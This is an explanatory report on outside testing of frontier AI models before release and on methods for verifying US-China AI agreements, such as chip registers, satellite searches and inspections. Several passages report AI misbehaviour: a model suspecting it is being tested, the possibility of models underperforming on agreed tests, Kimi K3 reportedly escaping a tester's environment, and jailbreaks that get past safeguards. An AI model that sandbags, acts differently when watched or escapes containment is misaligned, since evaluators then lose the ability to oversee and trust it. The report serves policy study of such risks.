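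They did not need permission for this, and researchers who wanted to test open-weight models more thoroughly would not need it either. If a government promised that such models would meet some standard, any competent laboratory could therefore test the claim and dispute it. Closed American models are harder to examine. When the same critics tried one of their prompts on OpenAI's system, the company terminated their accounts. This counted in favour of OpenAI's safeguards, but it also meant that the critics could continue testing only if OpenAI allowed it.

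## Early access for outside testers, 2023 to 2026

A company that keeps its model closed controls what outsiders can find out about it. Early access partly remedies this, because testers may find a serious problem while the developer can still delay the release. If the United States and China ever promised each other to keep dangerous models off the market, these tests would be the most obvious way to check compliance. How much the tests could show depends on what the testers receive.

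### What a tester receives

A developer can offer four main kinds of access, alone or together.

| What the tester receives | What it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A query interface like the one customers use | How the model behaves with its safeguards on | Abilities that the safeguards block |
| A version with reduced or no safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got around them | How the company trained it, and what other models exist |
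| Internal documents and answers from staff | Training methods, known problems, earlier test results | Anything the company leaves out |
| A place inside the laboratory | Training runs, unreleased models and internal use | Projects the company keeps from the evaluator |

Most frontier models are trained to refuse certain requests and have separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A tester who faces both safeguards may learn that a model refuses to write attack software but not whether it could. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the abilities of several American models with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. The scores may therefore understate what those models could do for someone who removed both.

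The length of testers' access also matters. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One of GPT-4's testers told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only after two months.

Testers usually sign confidentiality agreements because they may see trade secrets or working attacks. These agreements can limit what the public learns. METR, an American research group that measures the abilities of AI models, disclosed that its 2025 report on GPT-5 needed approval from OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff.

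### Voluntary testing in London and Washington

Britain and the United States set up testing institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where leading companies backed government-supported testing of new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute their new models before release.

The American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published their findings that November and December, shortly after each model's release.

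Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The American one started as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change is consistent with an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is mentioned in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

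On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

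Trump added a second route with an executive order on June 2. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describe how it works:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
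2. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets and guard against insiders who might leak them.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create compulsory licensing or approval. Officials therefore cannot use the order to demand access to a model. They have other powers, as the Commerce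 Department showed that same month when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

The framework is the confidential document that campaigners asked Trump to publish. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had finished the framework on August 3 but had not disclosed the document, the tests or the starting date. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

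The American center has also become less open. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department in August, citing press reports that the center had removed documents about its testing agreements and had been blocked from publishing assessments. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Two former officials told AP that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

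Britain's institute has more money, but its access depends partly on the US government. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

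Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that by October 11 the White House had reversed its decision to block British testing.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

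The American center, CAISI, can test most leading Chinese models without this kind of permission because it can download them. Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025.

In the first evaluation, published in September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. A later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, included a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely a model's answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. This added a political question to CAISI's safety testing, one that Beijing was bound to resent.

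#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to all nine in advance, so it could not drop tests that favoured DeepSeek. It kept the questions in one benchmark, PortBench, private, and used another whose questions only a few outside parties may have seen.

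To compare models across different tests, the center borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should solve it half the time. The center fitted these scores to all the results, then converted them to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than 12 times as high.

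The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of about two months. Part of the reason appears in the scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
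| PortBench (private software tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private reasoning puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's model nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the public tests but fell well behind on the two whose questions are not public. Its training data may have included some of the public questions, or the private tests may measure things it does badly. Estimates of the gap depend on which tests are used. Khanna's letter, written after stronger Chinese models had appeared, puts the gap at three to six months. Two governments would have to agree on the tests before they could agree to restrict models above some level of ability.

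#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published an assessment dated July 8. CAISI staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on the center's own servers with the settings Z.ai recommended. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. They also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

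The model performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks evaluators gave it that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

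The center tested the downloaded model, but not any extra filters that Z.ai's online service might have. Anyone who runs the model independently can remove its trained refusals, so a determined user could get at least as much from it as these results show.

Z.ai had published no results of its own for hacking, agent security or safeguards, so the US government gave the public information that Z.ai had not. CAISI mentions no cooperation from Z.ai or DeepSeek, and it didn't need any to test their models. But it could hardly have tested American models with their filters off without the help of Anthropic and OpenAI.

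British and American evaluators jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but fell well short of the best American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. One test, described by TechInformed, required a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

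Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters only after the evaluation, so the evaluators presumably used its online service. According to Khanna's letter, the model escaped from another tester's environment in August and reached the open internet. Outside testing can therefore cause some of the accidents it is meant to prevent, particularly if the tester's security is poor.

#### Early or open, but rarely both

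Chinese institutes cannot study American models in the same way. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that most American frontier models are closed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China. A Chinese researcher could download one of the weaker American open-weight models, but would learn little from it about the strongest systems.

If the two governments made the same promise about released models, Washington could check most Chinese compliance itself, while Beijing would depend largely on American companies. This might make Beijing reluctant to agree, although Chinese developers could reduce Washington's advantage by keeping their best models closed. Alibaba already keeps some of its models closed.

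Washington can test an open-weight model only once everyone else has it, which limits its advantage. If American testers then find that the model helps people make weapons, its developer cannot recall the copies. Developers of closed American models can offer tests before release and withdraw a model afterwards, but outsiders can examine it only on the developers' terms.

### China's checks before release

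China already has a form of early access, but only for its own officials. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, it may have to pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. The technical standard for these assessments requires at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers in at least 90 percent of a sample. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials put batches of questions to companies' models, many about politics and Xi Jinping.

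Beijing therefore has more legal power before a public launch than Washington claims under its voluntary framework. But much of this power serves political control of content, and it covers models less completely than services. Poe Zhao, the analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that publishing a model's parameters may not clearly count as offering a service to the public. A developer might therefore release an open-weight model worldwide without the checks that a chatbot using it would need in China.

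In 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 addressed more extreme dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, including models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. The committee asks developers to check safety during training. Zhao notes that the framework is guidance, so it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access. The regulators' own inspections do not fill this gap, because an inspector who arrives before launch may know little about what happened during months of training.

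### An evaluator inside the laboratory

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a more demanding arrangement in September 2026 as part of his case for slowing development. An independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with the same kind of access as an employee, including to the systems that train new models. Agreed checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

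An evaluator embedded in a company could see much that a test before release misses. If a model tried to escape during training, the evaluator could read the records that week. The evaluator could also learn of a powerful model that the company used only for its own research, and ask engineers why they had abandoned an earlier version. A Chinese inspector who examines a service before launch has no continuing role like this.

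The evaluator would still depend on the company. AP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their work. Evaluators might also come to share the outlook of the people around them. American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had been too deferential. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss would face even more pressure to be agreeable.

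In December the White House set dates for a looser outside check. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies behind the September accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. An independent committee of each company's board will "aim" to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance. Reuters mentions no minimum level of access, so the auditor might see much less than an embedded evaluator would.

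In October the federal agencies CAISSI, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls during training or testing. According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend independent evaluation of a company's controls, monitoring and ability to detect such incidents. The company's senior leaders would still decide whether the risks were low enough to start or resume a training run.

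This does little to reassure Beijing. An American evaluator would report to an American company and perhaps to Washington, and Chinese officials would have to take the findings on trust. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI also do not bind Chinese developers.

### Two weeks with a neutral institute

In November Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help each side understand the other's methods but would not give either access to the other's models. An institute in a third country might be easier for both to accept.

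Suppose the leading developers in both countries give an institute in Singapore two weeks of access to every new frontier model before release. The institute can query each model with the filters on and off, and it will publish whether each model passes the agreed tests. Suppose also that both governments have promised that their developers will not release a model that can carry out certain serious cyberattacks.

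The institute could confirm that a developer had submitted its model on time. Completing one of the attacks would show that the model had the ability, whatever the developer claimed. The institute could also check whether the developer later published the same open-weight model it had submitted. The developer would hand over a digital fingerprint of the model's file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the institute would compare it with the fingerprint of the published version. For a closed model, the institute could only repeat some of its tests on the public service and look for differences.

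The institute would have learned much less if the model had completed none of the attacks. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 500 attempts has a 39 percent chance of seeing it, and one who makes 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Complicated attacks can take hours each, so two weeks may not be enough. A month after the model's release, someone might also discover a better way of using it.

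The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in about 13 percent of the conversations in one automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than in ordinary use, and a developer could train one to do badly on the agreed tasks. The institute would be more likely to catch either problem if it varied the tests and kept some of them secret, but it could not rule them out.

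The more serious omissions are models that never reach Singapore. The institute would not know about a model that a developer failed to declare. A company could also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it, perhaps to find software flaws or to design its successor. Such unreleased models exist, since the American center has tested some. If a model caused an accident during training, a test of the finished version might not reveal it.

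Suppose that 60 percent of dangerous models reach the institute and that two weeks of testing expose half of those. The chance of detection is then 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. In the repeated game between two states, this would deter a patient government with d = 0.8, since the threshold there is 0.17 if detection also brings the reputational loss of 5. It would fall just short of the 0.33 needed to deter a government with d = 0.6. Longer tests that exposed 70 percent of the dangerous models reaching the institute would raise the chance to 0.42, enough to deter both governments.

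But this calculation assumes that cheats choose at random which models to submit. A government that meant to break its promise could tell a developer to withhold the dangerous model from the institute. The chance of detection would then fall towards zero, however good the tests were. Early access is therefore much better suited to a promise about which models companies may sell than to one about which models they may build.

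Both countries would also worry about what they might lose. American developers would fear that someone in Singapore could copy a model that had no safeguards, or learn enough from its answers to train a rival. ABC News reports that US officials already accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American systems. They might also want to keep a model from foreigners until the software flaws it could find had been repaired. The White House was reluctant to share new models even with Britain, a close ally, so it would probably be more reluctant to share them with an institute that also worked with China.

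Chinese developers planning to publish their models would have less to lose from theft, but testers with two weeks of exclusive access could expose a weakness before the developers had time to fix it. Beijing might suspect that the institute would pass results to Washington, which could use them to justify new restrictions on Chinese models. Beijing would certainly resist questions like those behind the "CCP alignment score". A two-week delay would worry companies in both countries, especially if a rival outside the arrangement could release first.

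### When a refusal tells others something

A developer might refuse to take part or withdraw after a few rounds, and observers would wonder what it had to hide. The more often developers with nothing to hide would do the same, the less observers should conclude from it.

Suppose observers put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 20 percent, and that developers refuse testing 60 percent of the time when their model is dangerous and 10 percent of the time when it is safe. A refusal should then raise the estimate to 60 percent. But if half the developers with safe models refuse, perhaps because they fear theft, it should rise only to about 23 percent.

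Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from Britain is close to the second case. It became public when Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described it as one of two times within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The company was apparently following the White House's request, so its refusal is better evidence of American policy than of anything about the model. Without that request, the refusal might have suggested that Anthropic was worried about what the institute would find.

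Governments could make refusals more informative by agreeing in advance which ones are legitimate. They might allow a short delay to repair software flaws, provided the developer explains it to the institute. They could also publish a calendar of tests and let the institute announce when a developer fails to provide a model on time. A developer that withdrew would then find it harder to claim that nothing had changed, since it had previously judged the risks of access acceptable.

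Confidential arrangements produce no such signal. Under the White House framework, the public does not know which models the government expects to test, so it cannot notice when one is missing. A refusal may also mean little if the developer is about to publish the model anyway. A Chinese company could turn the institute away and truthfully say that anyone could test the model in two weeks, though by then it would be too late to recall the model.

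## Research on verifying AI agreements, 2024 to 2026

An outside tester can examine only the models that a developer hands over. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of other models in the computing used to train them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months in a large data centre, and only a few companies can make such chips. A government would struggle to hide a data centre of that size, although it could hide the finished model on a hard drive.

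On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which helps to organise the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper argues that verification could let the two countries cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each would be more confident that the other was keeping its word. It discusses three approaches and describes them as complementary. Broadly, oversight-based verification draws evidence from people with access to a developer's work, proof-based verification from records that are mathematically hard to fake, and infrastructure-based verification from the chips and data centres. Most methods in earlier proposals fit one of these descriptions.

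### From a broad aim to a checkable claim

Shih and colleagues examine how a goal for AI can become a concrete claim that others can check. For example, a promise by the United States and China not to secretly develop dangerous AI would be too vague to check. They could instead promise that no developer in either country will train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without declaring the run in advance. Daley (2026) analyses a similar promise in *Proving the Negative* and thinks it plausible if each government values warning of the other's progress and neither expects a small lead to last.

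The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it depends on chips, which inspectors can count. Even so, this promise contains several claims. Baker and colleagues divide the general problem into four:

- The developer trained its declared models in the way it described.
- Those models have the properties the agreement requires, such as passing certain tests.
- Known data centres did no large-scale work that their owners failed to declare.
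- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a scattered collection of chips large enough to break the rule.

An inspector who confirmed every detail of a declared training run could still miss a hidden data centre. Negotiators would also have to decide how to count a run that a developer splits between two companies or moves to rented chips in a third country.

Narrower claims need less evidence. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* suggests several. One is that a set of chips only runs finished models (inference) and never trains new ones. Another is that the model a company uses for internal research is the same one that passed agreed tests. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the idea. It wants governments and companies to decide early which claims to verify, because some tools can check only one.

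### Counting and locating chips

The most direct way to track computing power is to register every advanced AI chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because the supply chain is so narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Chinese factories would need monitoring too, which would require Beijing's consent.

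Investigators would have to trace the chips that companies sold before a register began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that roughly a million chips would stay unaccounted for. A country could also smuggle in new chips through front companies or report working chips as scrapped.

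Inspectors can confirm a chip's location by visiting it, or the chip can help to prove its location remotely by exchanging signals with servers in known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location. The remote method reveals only roughly where a chip is, but a full register of chips would reveal much more, including each country's total computing power and perhaps which sites serve its armed forces.

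Washington may build part of this system for its own purposes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. Government officials, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks. The same methods could help monitor an international agreement, but Beijing would have reason to distrust a system that began as a tool for enforcing American export controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature.

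### Searching for hidden data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups methods by how much cooperation they require from the country under suspicion. National technical means require the least. Satellites can look for data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that finding data centres by satellite works well for sites that draw at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this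 is weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records can narrow the search if a utility shares them. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw power around the clock, and a government could hide chips at a site that already uses a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Countries already expect their rivals to photograph them from space, so satellite monitoring reveals little more. Spies and hackers can learn far more about a hidden site, but they also learn about everything else they come across, so a government is unlikely to agree to make their work easier.

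### A training run that shrinks

Whether any of these methods works depends heavily on the size of the training run. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice, so one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds to reach the limit of 10^26 operations. Finishing in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) would take about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, which would make the site hard to miss.

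Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models.

| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 13.5 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
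| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |

If the governments leave the limit at 10^26, it will stay fairly easy to monitor but will restrain developers less each year. After two years, a developer could stay just below it and build a model that would have taken nine times as much computing when the governments signed. If the governments lower the limit to keep the same models out of reach, they will have to find clusters of 3,200 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

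A cheat could also keep the run small from the start by using 9,600 chips for 300 days. Scher and Thiergart also worry about training spread across several sites. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could do the whole run in 100 days, and each would draw only 7 megawatts. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities after training if it uses more computing on each problem, so the limit would miss some improvements altogether.

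Koopmanschap and Barten found four published proposals that would make training illegal above a set limit, and the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. With the chips in the example, a 100-day run would reach the lowest limit on about 290 chips and the highest on about 290,000.

The lowest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and would ban larger ones. Satellites could not enforce such low limits, so the draft would also require any group of more than 16 H100-class chips to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of the chips in the example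 would take 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one.

The MIRI draft also restricts research, which is even harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

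### Monitoring what known chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what the chips are doing. Power meters are the least intrusive option. They can show when chips are busy and may help to distinguish training from inference, while revealing little about the model. But an operator could run unneeded computations to disguise the pattern of power use, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would catch a well-resourced government trying to evade them.

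Network taps record the data that chips exchange, or digital fingerprints of those data. Chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions, so Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections themselves. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links, with external links fast enough to send answers but too slow to join a large training run efficiently. Inspectors could check this without reading any code. An operator might still evade the limit with a concealed cable or a training method that needs less communication.

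Taps expose more than power meters do, because the traffic may include the model itself. They also need a recording device that neither side can secretly alter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors (2026)* proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

The chips could also keep records of their own work. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the least room for error, but it requires everyone to trust the chip's designer, so Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia and American officials would have to trust Huawei. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in devices outside the chip, which can use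 older technology that both countries could inspect or manufacture together.

### Proving what the chips ran

Proof-based methods try to establish exactly which computation took place. One of them repeats small parts of the work:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model, along with the code and data it is using, and gives the other side a digital fingerprint of each saved version.
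2. The other side chooses some stretches of the training at random.
3. The developer releases the saved material for those stretches to a secure data centre, where computers repeat the work and compare the results with the fingerprints.
4. Inspectors add up the chip time that the declared work explains. The time left over must be too short for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has faked 20 of them. If the computers repeat 100 stretches, they have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one fake.

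Unaccounted-for chip time is a bigger problem. A data centre with 29,000 chips can complete the 10^26-operation training run in 100 days, so inspectors must account for at least 73 percent of its yearly chip time to rule out such a run. If training a model with the same ability takes only a ninth as much computing two years later, they must account for 97 percent.

Repeating a calculation may also give slightly different results, because chips may add the numbers in a different order. *AViD Workshop 2026 (2026)*, an account of a May meeting of verification engineers, describes a Harvard researcher's prototype that overcomes this problem for inference. A developer might still design its code or data to pass a partial check, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

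A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that a computation produced a certain result without handing over the model or the data. Dong, at Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already provide such proofs to outsiders. This is true for small computations, but for large models, producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. The *AViD Workshop 2026* account describes rapid progress in the last two years.

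Confidential computing is faster, and some AI chips already offer it. The chip runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement identifying the program and the model. This again requires trusting the manufacturer, and someone with physical access to the chip may be able to extract its keys. Current versions also work poorly with the largest models. Even a perfect proof covers only the participating chips, so it cannot reveal a training run in a hidden data centre.

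### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Much of the technology for monitoring chips does not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors can count chips, set up cameras and confirm that nobody has moved the equipment. On-site inspection can also expose many secrets, such as how a company arranges its data centre and who works there. A host can frustrate inspectors by delaying a visit or removing equipment before they arrive.

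To prevent such delays, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member state to request an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. He also describes a more routine model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A resident inspector at an AI data centre would have more time than a visiting delegation to notice something odd, but also to learn the operator's secrets.

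Whistleblowers can reveal almost any kind of breach, including secret research that needs few chips. Scher suggests offering them money and asylum for their families. He models the payments on a US programme for reporting securities fraud. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

How well this would work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal they are. If each participant in a secret project had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92 percent with 500 participants and 22 percent with 50. A government would choose its most loyal engineers, and anyone who told foreigners about the project would risk prosecution for espionage. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about it.

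Interviews can uncover inconsistencies in what employees say. But officials can coach employees beforehand, and companies will fear that a foreign interviewer is there to learn their methods. Scher considers adding lie detectors, though he acknowledges that their reliability is unproven. He suggests that even a weak signal might justify a closer look.

### When inspection reveals too much

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons because of a problem with inspection. It must reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but what it reveals may also help an enemy in a later war. If the least intrusive inspection that would satisfy one government exposes too much for the other to accept, they will not reach an agreement, even if both want restraint.

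The fear has some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

Inspections that expose secrets can make an agreement harder to sustain, as the repeated game between two states shows. When inspection exposed no secrets, a patient government (d = 0.8) would keep to the agreement if its rival had at least a 25 percent chance of detecting a breach. If inspection exposes secrets worth c to each state every year until the agreement ends, mutual restraint is worth 3 − c instead of 3. A state then loses less if its cheating ends the agreement, so the required chance of detection rises to 0.5 / (2 − c). The numbers below are invented.

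| Inspection | Chance of detection | Yearly cost of exposed secrets (c) | Detection needed | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.26 | No |
| Moderate | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Thorough | 0.80 | 1.5 | 1.00 | No |

Thorough inspection catches most breaches, but it fails here because it exposes so many secrets that the agreement is hardly worth keeping. If no moderate level of inspection were available, the two states would race to develop AI.

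AI data centres are particularly sensitive because, as Daley notes, the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who wanted only to measure a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Inspection could expose fewer secrets if computers, rather than people, examined the material. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the two countries jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. One country submits its code and models, the other submits its tests, and neither can read the other's submission. The computers use digital fingerprints to confirm that the material is genuine, then report only whether it complies with the rules. If this scheme had the same 80 percent detection rate as thorough inspection but exposed secrets worth only 0.5 a year,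 restraint would hold.

Daley also wants the inspected country to be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed, a property he calls filterability. He considers this unproven for frontier computing when the adversary is a state. Better AI could also make harmless-looking data more revealing. For example, a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. If a country feared revealing too much, it would release less. Its rival would then become more suspicious and demand more access, which would increase the first country's fear.

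Technology also can't settle how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements, and he expects similar disputes over the smallest undeclared training run that verification must be able to detect.

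The neutral data centre is a good way to check sites that a country has declared. It helps much less with a suspected hidden site, because someone would still have to go inside, and the site might be on a military base.

### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | What it would check | Main evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Where chips are, whether they train large models, and whether test results are genuine | Physical access until better technology is ready | Most methods need years of research |
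| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Rules on models, data and code where developers use thousands of chips | Six overlapping layers of evidence | Operators could probably get around the technical layers today |
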